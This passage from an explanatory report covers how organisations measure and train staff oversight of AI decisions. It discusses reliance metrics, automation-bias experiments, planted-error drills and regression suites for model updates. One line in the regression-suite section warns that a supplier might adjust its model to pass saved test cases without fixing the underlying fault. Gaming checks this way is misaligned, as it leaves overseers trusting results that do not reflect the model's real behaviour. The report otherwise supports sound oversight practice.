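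The office can reduce the bias by making a separate estimate for each type of error. In the example, caseworkers might have caught nine of 10 planted rent errors but only three of 10 missing jobs. If the real errors they found were six rent errors and three missing jobs, the estimates would be about seven rent errors and 10 missing jobs, for a total of 17. Missing jobs would make up most of the errors they overlooked. The method fails if caseworkers find no real errors of a type, because zero divided by any catch rate is zero. The estimate would be the same whether the model never made that error or staff missed it every time.

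Experts could check the estimate by reviewing a random sample of the claims that caseworkers accepted. This avoids the assumption about difficulty but needs a large sample. If six errors remained among roughly 1,000 accepted claims, a sample of 200 would contain about one of them.

### What the reviewer would have decided alone

Staff who miss a model's error may have made the same error without the model, so a miss does not necessarily show over-reliance. Suppose caseworkers accept 70% of the model's wrong pension calculations and 70% of its outdated rents. Colleagues who decide the same claims without the model get the pensions wrong 60% of the time and the rents wrong 10% of the time. The model has therefore added 10 percentage points to the error rate on pensions and 60 points on rents. Over-reliance is a serious problem only with the rents, although caseworkers caught 30% of the model's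 errors in both categories.

The office can get this unaided baseline in two ways. It can ask each caseworker to decide the claim before she sees the output and then let her change her mind, or it can randomly choose which caseworkers see the output and compare the two groups.

The first method shows how the output affected a particular person's decision. But it also changes the task, because a caseworker who has already studied the file may find errors she would normally miss, or defend her first answer out of pride. The second method doesn't change the task, but it can detect over-reliance only in the group as a whole. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial that uses this second method, counting the questions that more people answer correctly alone than with AI advice.

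Most researchers use the first method, in which people decide before they see the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 20 of which used this method. Only four, including some of those 20, showed the advice from the start, as an office normally does. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or online workers. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how professionals behave in ordinary work.

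### One set of decisions, several measures

Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on how to measure reliance. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Caseworkers decide 200 claims, each of which they can either pay or refuse, and then see the model's output:

| First decision | Model's output | Claims | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | All stay right |
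| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 switch to the right answer, 12 stay wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 21 stay right, 9 switch to the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | All stay wrong |

The main measures in the review give these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 159/200, or 80% | Whether the model helped |
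| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the model ÷ all decisions | 167/200, or 84% | Whether the person already agreed, and who was right |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 27/60, or 45% | Whether the switches were wise |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 39/60, or 65% | Which kind of mistake people made |
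| Relative AI reliance | Switches from wrong to right ÷ cases where only the model was right | 18/30, or 60% | What people do when the model is wrong |
| Relative self-reliance | Right decisions kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 21/30, or 70% | What people do when the model is right |

The formulas for the last two measures follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). These measures are the most useful for diagnosis because each covers one kind of mistake. Low relative AI reliance is a sign of under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance is a sign of over-reliance. Neither counts the 140 cases in which the caseworker and the model agreed at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell in such cases whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently.

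"Over-reliance" can refer to three different figures. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, counts every wrong output that people follow, which gives 29 out of 50, or 58%. But in 20 of those 29 cases, caseworkers had already made the same mistake on their own. If the office counts only cases where they started with the right answer, the figure is nine out of 30, or 30%. The formula in the review's appendix divides the same nine by all 60 disagreements, which gives 15%. This last figure also falls when the model improves and is right in more of the disagreements, even if people follow its wrong advice as readily as before. An office that compares its result with a published one should check the denominator first.

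The review also describes a dominance view, which only two of the 22 experiments used. It labels each combination of first decision, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental. The dominance view could suit an office that wants to study shared errors, because it includes the 20 cases that relative self-reliance leaves out.

None of these measures suits a model that outputs an amount of money, so researchers use the weight of advice instead. This is the distance a person moves from her first estimate towards the model's figure, divided by the distance between the two. If she estimates a rent of £600, sees the model's figure of £700 and settles on £640, the weight is 0.4. The review's appendix appears to print this fraction upside down. Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not show whether the move was wise.

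Real data suggest that offices should measure under-reliance as carefully as over-reliance. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These two kinds of disagreement made up about 21% and 13% of all cases respectively, so every 100 decisions included roughly 14 cases of under-reliance and three of over-reliance. The balance could differ in an office where staff see the output first, because people who have already committed to an answer may be unusually reluctant to change it.

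### Scoring a draft

A letter drafted by a language model is harder to score than a recommendation to pay or refuse, because a caseworker can keep some sentences, rewrite others and ask the model for a new version. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as the switch fraction do not work well in such cases, because they assume one piece of advice and one right answer. It suggests measuring how much of the text people change, how their reliance develops during the conversation, whether they click on sources, and whether they achieve their goal.

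The organisers should score each planted error separately by checking whether it is still in the final letter. The amount of editing can be misleading, because one caseworker might rewrite three paragraphs of a refusal letter to make it kinder and leave the wrong savings limit in place, while another might change only the limit. For the false-challenge rate, the organisers can list the correct facts in the draft beforehand and count how many the caseworker makes wrong. Changes of tone should not count towards either score.

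### Noticing, reporting and stopping

A reviewer can notice an error without reporting it, or report it without stopping the decision. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that Article 14 expects overseers to interpret and override outputs and also to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

An office should therefore keep three scores. In the drill before the course, the results for the 200 planted errors might be:

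| Score | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The caseworker identifies what is wrong | 150, or 75% |
| Reporting | She logs the fault where the model's owner will see it | 60, or 30% |
| Stopping | The wrong decision does not go out | 120, or 60% |

The 60% catch rate matches the last row, but the other two rows change how to interpret it. In at least 30 cases, someone saw the error and the wrong decision still went out. They may have doubted their own judgement, lacked the authority to override the model or been behind on their target, and getting better at spotting errors would not have helped. In at least 60 cases, a caseworker stopped the error but did not report it, so the model could make the same mistake on a colleague's next claim. The false-challenge rate needs to be broken down in the same way, because a needless report wastes less of the claimant's time than a needless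 refusal.

Noticing is the hardest of the three to measure. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted the AI's work without properly evaluating it. Some described approving commands or repeatedly asking for fixes without thinking about the content. The researchers found no single behaviour that reliably showed whether someone was paying attention. For example, a short instruction could be careless or efficient, and a long exchange could consist of little more than "yes" and "fix this".

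Time on the page and the number of documents opened are therefore weak evidence. It is better to ask the caseworker, before she signs, to write one line about anything that looks wrong. The organisers should ask this for every file in the drill, because asking only about files with planted errors would give the errors away. The question may also make her more careful, so the office could include it for a random half of the caseworkers and see whether their catch rate is higher. If the organisers wait until the debriefing to ask, some people will wrongly remember having had doubts.

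Stopping can also mean halting the model altogether. If a drill on a copy of the system simulates a failed data feed, rejecting one claim at a time is not enough. The useful score is the number of wrong decisions that go out before someone with the authority halts the model. In an office where 40 caseworkers each sign 40 claims in a seven-hour day, every hour of delay lets through about 230 more decisions.

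## Whether practice with failures makes people better at catching them

Staff may catch more errors in a second drill than in the first because practice helped, because the files were easier, or because they suspected someone was testing them. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers have to give one group practice with failures, give a similar group something else, and test both on the same new failures. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several such experiments with a simulated spacecraft.

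Engineering students supervised the craft's life-support system, which ran by itself until a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The aid could fail by raising no alarm, which could lead to an omission error, or by naming the wrong fault, which could lead to a commission error. Students could check the aid by clicking on gauges and graphs, but each reading disappeared after 10 seconds, and they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

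In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey spent four hours teaching 24 students to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, the students practised on ten faults with a diagnostic aid. The researchers told all of them that it might fail and that they should check it. The aid worked perfectly for half the students but missed two of the ten faults for the other half. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told this second group how well they had detected the faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last. The results cover 23 students because one had not followed the instructions.

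| | Met missed alarms in practice | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Clicks for information per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |

The groups were very small. The figures for the first missed alarm are consistent with 2 of 11 students in one group and 8 of 10 in the other, which give Wilson intervals of 5% to 48% and 49% to 94%. Practice very probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

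The warning alone did little to help students catch the first missed alarm. By the second, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had practiced, so they seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the other group had from practice. They probably learned from it because the oxygen or pressure eventually went far out of range. A benefits office often gets no such signal, but a drill followed by a debriefing can provide one.

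Practice with missed alarms did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Both groups had looked at about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting earlier diagnoses. The students who had practised seem to have learned to distrust only the aid's alarms, which was reasonable because it had not yet given them a wrong diagnosis. However, Bahner and colleagues note that an earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

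The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. On those faults, the students who later rejected its wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Whether students caught the error depended largely on whether they were already in the habit of checking the readings.

### When the practice contains wrong diagnoses

In a companion experiment with 24 people, those who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning. However, Bahner and colleagues point out that this kind of practice did not make people look at the gauges more often while the aid reported no fault. Five of the 24 participants (about 21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

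A larger experiment measured the effect of earlier failures on commission errors. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a test of 88 students, all of whom had heard that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure (20.4%) followed this last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the same 88 students, so the two papers count as one experiment.

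Putting the experiments together shows how little the benefit transferred from one kind of failure to the other:

| Failure in practice | Later missed alarms | Later wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | 18% overlooked the first one, compared with 80% of those who only heard a warning | No detectable benefit |
| Wrong diagnoses | No extra checking while the aid reported no fault | 4.5% followed one, compared with 20.4% of those who only heard a warning |

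The error rates can be compared only within each experiment, because the 74% who followed a wrong diagnosis in 2008 and the 20.4% who did so in 2012 used different versions of the simulation. Reichenbach and colleagues also admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand.

The table suggests that caseworkers at the benefits office who practise only on wrong recommendations may be no better at noticing that two claims share a bank account when the model raises no alert. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. Suppose the office's model reads incomes, looks for duplicate claims, recommends a decision and drafts the letter. Each of these four functions can leave something out or get something wrong, so staff would need to practise catching eight kinds of error.

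Manzey and colleagues also had students rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block. One wrong diagnosis at the start made trust fall sharply among students who saw it. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the fall, and even then they trusted the aid less than students who had seen no failure. But their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over two hours, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to check a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. So if a survey shows that caseworkers trust a model again, their office cannot conclude that they have stopped checking it.

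### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Even complete checking did not always reveal the error. In the first experiment in the 2012 paper, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. When the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the students with the aid could probably have found it alone. Following the wrong diagnosis was therefore over-reliance in the strict sense.

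Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong, but had spent no longer on each one than they did when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it.

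Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Since the questions came after the decision, the students may instead have remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect rather than what they saw. In either case, training caseworkers to open the tenancy agreement is not enough. In practice sessions, the office could ask them to type in the rent from the agreement before the screen shows the model's figure, so that they have to read it.

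### How this fits with the claim that training fails

These results seem to contradict the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and stated that people cannot overcome complacency "with simple practice". Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both the review and the Berlin experiments, so an outright contradiction would be surprising.

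Most of the conflict comes from the words "prevent" and "practice". The Berlin experiments reduced errors but did not prevent them, since 18% of the students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the next one. They also support the review's point about instructions, because 80% of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the first missed alarm. Those students had also practised a lot with the aid, but only while it was working. Manzey and colleagues cite the review in support of giving operators experience with failures.

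Training may still help despite the review's conclusion, but the Berlin results do not prove that a drill solves the problem. The review found the bias in experts as well as novices, even though experts have usually seen their systems fail at some point. Either their ordinary experience did not include the right failures, or its effect wore off. The Berlin results cannot show which, because the students worked for only a few hours in a laboratory.

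### Surprise in the flight simulator

In the Berlin experiments, nobody told the students when the aid would fail. Much professional training is more predictable. Airline pilots often know which emergency is coming in a simulator session, and they practise the response until they get it right.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether pilots can still use a skill learned this way when they are surprised. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from four stalls, in which the wings lose lift, and four other upsets. Each then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half faced the unexpected stall first. To create the surprise, the researchers said that the next part of the session was about illusions of motion. Just as the stall began, they asked the pilot to rate his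 motion sickness on a scale at the side of the cockpit.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, and long enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help push the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

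No pilot completed more recovery steps when surprised by the stall than when expecting it, although all of them recovered without a dangerous loss of height. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond when surprised and 2.0 seconds when expecting the stall, but part of the difference must come from the surprised pilots looking away at the sickness scale. Many pilots missed steps even when they expected the stall, so they had not fully mastered the recovery. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have made the skill resistant to surprise.

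They also cite a simulator study by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), which found that pilots responded more slowly and had trouble applying familiar procedures when abnormal events came unexpectedly. The 2017 experiment added a check that the events had surprised the pilots, which the 2013 study did not report.

Landman told Inside Science that pilots whose training was more unpredictable and varied did better in a surprising test. In that experiment, 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft for about half an hour. Ten knew what would fail and repeated the same failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with varied timing, wind and affected side, and learned what had failed only after their first attempt at each block.

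Both groups then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later stopped working properly. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

During practice, however, pilots in the varied group had taken longer to identify the rudder failures, so an instructor who judged the two methods by performance in training would have chosen the worse one. An office can make the same mistake if it drops a mixed set of practice files because caseworkers score lower on it.

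In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a failure neither group had practised. The two groups took similar lengths of time to identify the problem. The varied group had learned to combine what it knew about engines, rudders and speed in a new way, but this gave it no detectable advantage with a faulty instrument. As in Berlin, the benefit was limited to failures similar to those people had practised. The experiment was also small, and pilots took the tests in the same session as the practice.

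The benefits office can vary its practice files in a similar way. Suppose the model treats every wage as monthly. One practice file could show a four-weekly wage on payslips, another could show it only on a bank statement, and a third could include a missing payment that hides the pattern. The organisers should mix these with other kinds of error and with correct outputs, without telling anyone which is which. They could then test caseworkers on a fortnightly wage, which was in none of the practice files. Caseworkers who catch the error have understood that the model ignores the pay period, while those who miss it may have learned only to recognise a four-weekly payslip.

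Landman also told Inside Science that a training scenario is never as surprising as an emergency in real flight. The article also includes the view that the most important step may be to bring back basic flying skills, such as knowing what to do in a stall at high altitude. These two views are compatible. A caseworker who can't calculate a foreign pension needs to learn how, because surprise in training won't help her correct one that the model gets wrong.

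### Teaching people where a language model fails

Learning a model's failures one at a time is slow, so an organisation might prefer to tell staff what the model does badly. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. They used software to find patterns in its errors on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, then taught the patterns to people who answered such questions with the model's help. This did not improve people's accuracy.

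Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They reused the earlier lessons and questions but changed what they measured. Twenty participants said, for each of 20 questions, whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were unsure. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again.

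Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating the model's failures. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. People without graduate training in computer science improved by about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for people who had it.

The design leaves several other explanations open. No group judged the questions twice without the lessons, so a second look may have helped by itself. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because a trial with paid online workers had produced too many careless or confused answers.

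Some of the gain may also come from the scoring. On a few questions, the correct answer was that none of the lessons applied. Accuracy on these rose from zero to 63%, but before hearing the lessons, participants could not have known this answer. If five of the 20 questions were like this and counted towards the total, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points.

If people did learn when to avoid the model, the earlier failure to improve their accuracy still makes sense. Avoiding the model's wrong answer helps only if they can find the right one. The share of the model's errors that a lesson corrects is roughly

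share corrected = *k* × *r* × *s*,

where *k* is the share of errors that fit the pattern, *r* is how often people recognise the pattern, and *s* is how often they then get the answer right by themselves. Stringham and colleagues call *k* the coverage. They also calculate an error ratio, the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of correct ones among cases that fit the pattern. With a low ratio, people who follow the lesson will reject many correct outputs.

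Four-weekly wages are a very good topic for a lesson at the benefits office. In the earlier example, the model got all 30 claims with these wages wrong and about 19 of the other 970, so these claims account for about 61% of its errors. If caseworkers recognise four-weekly wages 80% of the time and then calculate them correctly 90% of the time, the lesson corrects about 44% of all the model's errors. If foreign pensions cause 10% of the errors, and caseworkers also recognise them 80% of the time but then get the pension right only 40% of the time, a lesson on foreign pensions corrects about 3%.

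Better models may have fewer failure patterns worth teaching to staff. Stringham and colleagues searched a set of school mathematics problems for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time, leaving out one topic on which accuracy was zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are now old, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But if a newer model's errors are spread across many topics, staff cannot learn them as a short list, and a general habit of checking becomes more important.

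### How long the benefit lasts

The training experiments tested people within hours. Bahner and colleagues held their practice session and test on the same day, Stringham and colleagues' participants finished everything within 75 minutes, and the pilots took their surprise tests straight after practice. Manzey and colleagues looked for a change over time within one session, and their data for the last diagnosis give some reason for caution:

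| Correct diagnoses before the last one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all the benefit of the early failure came from students who met the next wrong diagnosis soon afterwards. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups hardly differed. The gap shrank partly because students with no earlier failure did better after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, which is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. The lesson may also have been wearing off. However, the number of correct diagnoses had no statistically significant effect, and with so few errors the whole pattern could be chance.

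Twenty correct diagnoses is a short run. If the office's model is wrong in 5% of cases, a caseworker who handles 40 claims a day will see about two errors a day. If it is wrong in 0.1%, she will see about one every 25 working days, after roughly 1,000 correct outputs. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

An office can measure how much the effect of practice fades by giving everyone the same practice and testing different people at different times. Half the caseworkers, chosen at random, might take a test after one week and the rest after three months. The office should not test the same people on both dates, because the first test would also give them practice. The warned students in Berlin improved after a single failure, and caseworkers could too.

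Such a comparison needs more data than most offices would expect. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, an office needs about 80 independent results from each group. Twenty caseworkers with eight planted errors each would produce 160 results, but if results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, these provide only as much information as about 67 independent results. An office with 40 caseworkers therefore has roughly enough staff to compare two dates, but too few to compare four.

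In the letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues, planted targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common. If drills work partly by making model failures seem more common, some of the benefit may disappear when the drills stop and caseworkers return to ordinary work, even if they remember everything they learned.

### When people learn to reject too much

Practice with failures can also make people reject correct output. The Berlin experiments do not show whether this happened, because the researchers measured how much students checked and whether they accepted wrong diagnoses, but not how often they rejected correct ones. The students' lower trust is not evidence that they rejected correct diagnoses, since someone can check an aid closely and still accept its correct advice.

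Extra checking may also slow people down. The students who had practised with missed alarms clicked for information 32% more often while the aid reported no fault. In the 2012 experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked more readings but did not take detectably longer to decide. However, a spacecraft gauge takes a second to read, whereas a caseworker who opens more bank statements will probably need more time.

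Stringham and colleagues measured mistaken distrust and found it alongside mistaken trust. After learning that the model often failed on questions involving mathematics and calculation, participants expected it to succeed less often on questions about statistics (10 times, down from 16) and machine learning (two times, down from seven). Their accuracy fell from 50% to 31% on statistics and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. They had probably applied the lesson to questions that only sounded mathematical.

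Another lesson, that the model did well on sociology, seems to have had the opposite effect. Participants may have applied it to questions about moral scenarios. They predicted failure on these questions 16 times before the teaching and only three times afterwards, and their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The course therefore made people too suspicious of the model on some subjects and too trusting on others.

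A caseworker could make a similar error with the four-weekly wages. If she remembers the lesson as "the model gets irregular pay wrong", she might start to reject its averages for seasonal workers, which are usually right. In 1,000 claims, the lesson might help staff catch 27 of the 30 wrong four-weekly wages, up from 12. If it also made them reject 15 of 60 correct seasonal averages, up from three, the office would catch 15 more errors but reject 12 more correct averages.

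Trainers can reduce this risk by teaching when a failure does not occur as well as when it does. They could pair each practice file that has a four-weekly wage with one that has a seasonal wage the model averaged correctly. Caseworkers would have to say how the two differ before seeing the answers. The next drill should include similar pairs, with the correct file in each pair scored separately from other correct outputs. If staff reject many of the paired correct files but few other correct outputs, they have learned the lesson too broadly. If they reject more correct outputs of every kind than before, the practice has lowered their threshold for rejection, and another list of the model's faults could make that worse.

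## Using the results to change the model, the work and the training

When staff miss an error in a drill, the obvious response is more practice. But practice can make people too suspicious, its effect may fade, and it does nothing about a confusing screen or a manager who discourages objections. An organisation therefore needs a way to decide what each result should change. It can treat every finding like this:

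1. The organisers write down what happened without guessing at the cause, for example "24 of 30 reviewers accepted a refusal based on the wrong income".
2. They look for the cause. As the EDPS advises, they start with the tools, procedures and workload before they consider blaming the reviewer.
3. A senior manager gives the change to someone who can make it. A trainer cannot redesign a form, so a fault in the form needs an owner who controls the software and its budget.
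4. The owner agrees to a deadline and puts a temporary safeguard in place until then.
5. Before anything changes, the organisers choose a repeat test and the result it must reach. They close the finding only when it reaches that result.

### Sorting the findings

The pattern of misses is a good first clue to the cause:

| Pattern | Likely problem | First change to try | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
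| Most reviewers miss the error | The model, the screen or the workload | Correct the model, show the missing fact or reduce the caseload | The same type of error in new files |
| A few reviewers miss it | Their knowledge or habits | Coach them individually | Similar files for the same people |
| Reviewers notice it but don't report it | Authority or incentives | Change the rule or target that discourages them | The share of noticed errors they report |
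| Nobody could detect it from the screen | The evidence never reaches the reviewer | Add an automatic check or another source of data | Whether the check stops the error |

If most caseworkers miss an error, the organisers can compare miss rates on busy and quiet days. A rate of 70% on both suggests a problem with the model or the screen. If the rate is 30% on quiet days and 70% on busy ones, the caseload is the more likely cause. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for their tasks.

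When only a few people miss an error, they may just have been unlucky. Suppose six of 40 caseworkers miss one. If all 40 were equally skilled and each had a 15% chance of missing it, the office should expect six misses. Before arranging any coaching, the office can give the six another file with a similar error. By luck alone, about one would miss this one too. The chance that four or more would miss it is below 1%, so if that many do, they probably need help.

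Coaching does not help a caseworker who saw the error and kept quiet. The EDPS notes that people may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and wants job descriptions to reflect their reporting lines. Staff also need to know whom to tell. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser argues that organisations should teach people when to ask for help instead of telling them to be careful. He would score exercises by whether staff reported the AI's odd behaviour, not by whether it fooled them. His measure suits cases in which staff noticed the error and did nothing, but it is one practitioner's opinion, and an office that counted only reports would not learn which errors its staff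 fail to notice.

The organisers can test whether anyone could have detected an error by giving two experts the file and the screen, telling them that something is wrong and letting them take as long as they like. If both fail, human review cannot be the safeguard against that error, and the office should stop listing it as one. The bank's failed feed of missed-payment records is an example, because a file that shows no missed payments looks normal. Software has to check for such errors. The EDPS recommends building in safeguards that stop a system from operating beyond its intended function. For example, it suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared.

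### One error from the first drill to the second

The loan applicant with the wrong income illustrates the whole cycle. She earns £2,500 a month, but someone entered this as her annual income, and the model recommended refusal. The bank puts her application into a drill, and 24 of its 30 reviewers accept the refusal. Six colleagues decide the same case without seeing the recommendation, and five of them notice the wrong income. Reviewers evidently know enough to find the error. The problem is that the screen shows "Income: £2,500" without giving a period.

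| Change | Owner | Deadline | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers compare income with payslips before every refusal | Lending manager | The next day, until the input check works | A daily sample of refusals |
| The software holds any application whose annual income is below the annual rent | Head of lending software | Four weeks | It holds the original application |
| Reviewers practise on a related error | Head of training | Six weeks | The second drill |
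| The original application becomes a permanent test | The model's owner | Before the next software release | It runs after every change |
| A second drill | Drill organisers | Three months | At least 20 of 30 reviewers catch the error, and no more than three challenge a similar correct file |

Before switching the input check on, the bank tries it on last year's 5,000 applications. The check holds 60, and 45 of those have the wrong period. The other 15 are correct and come mostly from people living on savings. The bank had refused 36 of the 45 because of the error, and it now writes to those applicants, since correcting only the form would leave the wrong decisions in place.

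The trial also shows that the check misses applicants who pay no rent. It also misses the opposite mistake, in which someone enters a yearly income of £30,000 as monthly and the model uses an annual income of £360,000. The bank could then lend to someone who cannot repay. The head of lending software therefore adds an upper limit, and changes the screen to show "£2,500 a year (£208 a month)" so that a reviewer is more likely to notice an odd figure.

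The training case should be an error that the check lets through, since reviewers will rarely see the errors it catches again. In the new case, an applicant earns £580 a week, but her form lists £580 a month. The listed income comes to £6,960 a year, which is more than her annual rent of £6,000, so the software does not hold the application. Her payslips show that she earns about £30,000 a year. The trainers pair this file with one from a part-time worker who does earn £580 a month, so that reviewers don't simply learn to distrust low incomes.

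The bank keeps the original application as a permanent test, with "hold" as the expected result. It also adds a corrected copy, with an income of £30,000, that the model should approve. Without this second test, software that held every application would pass.

In the second drill, 22 of the 30 reviewers catch a new example of the weekly wage error, and two wrongly challenge a new part-time worker's case. Both results meet the bank's standard, so it closes the finding. The bank cannot tell how much the training helped, because it also changed the screen and used a different error. However, only nine of the 22 report the fault to the model's owner. The bank records this as a new finding for the lending manager, because the problem is now reporting faults rather than noticing them.

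### Keeping failures as permanent tests

Software developers call a fixed set of such cases a regression suite, and rerun it to check that a change has not brought back an old fault or caused a new one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a suite for products built on language models that would combine cases from the organisation's main tasks with known failures. It would run automatically whenever the organisation changed the model, its instructions, the way it finds documents, or a large part of the document collection. The new answers could be worded differently from the old ones, but they must not contain new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive information or more bias. If they do, the organisation can go back to the previous version.

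Because a language model's answers vary, each case may need several runs. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The suite should also contain cases that the model has always handled well, because an update can break those too. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For example, one model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered the howler monkey. The researchers tested small, openly available models on two sets of programming problems. On one set, after every update within the same family of models, the new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version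 had solved. On the other set, the figure was nearly 6% or more for every update.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign that would identify these cases without a full test. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of how much the two versions' word probabilities differed helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No sign worked best for every task or update. It is simpler to run the saved cases again, since most of the signs require access to the model's internal calculations, which an office that rents a commercial model won't have.

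Saving more cases improves the chance of catching errors introduced by an update. If an update breaks 2% of the cases that the old version got right, a random selection of 100 such cases has a 13% chance of containing none of the broken ones. With 150 cases, the chance is about 5%. Even a larger selection will miss a fault that affects only a type of claim it does not include.

A clean result can also make people careless. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers found code written by AI agents hard to review, and one way they coped was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. But the silent defects in the coding study passed automated checks. A supplier that knows the saved cases may also adjust its model to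 pass them without fixing the underlying fault, so the office should keep some variants to itself.

### When an update makes staff's knowledge out of date

A better model can lead to worse decisions if its errors move to cases where staff have learned to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with paid online workers. Each worker judged 150 objects in a game, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players earned four cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the game work out the answer, for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

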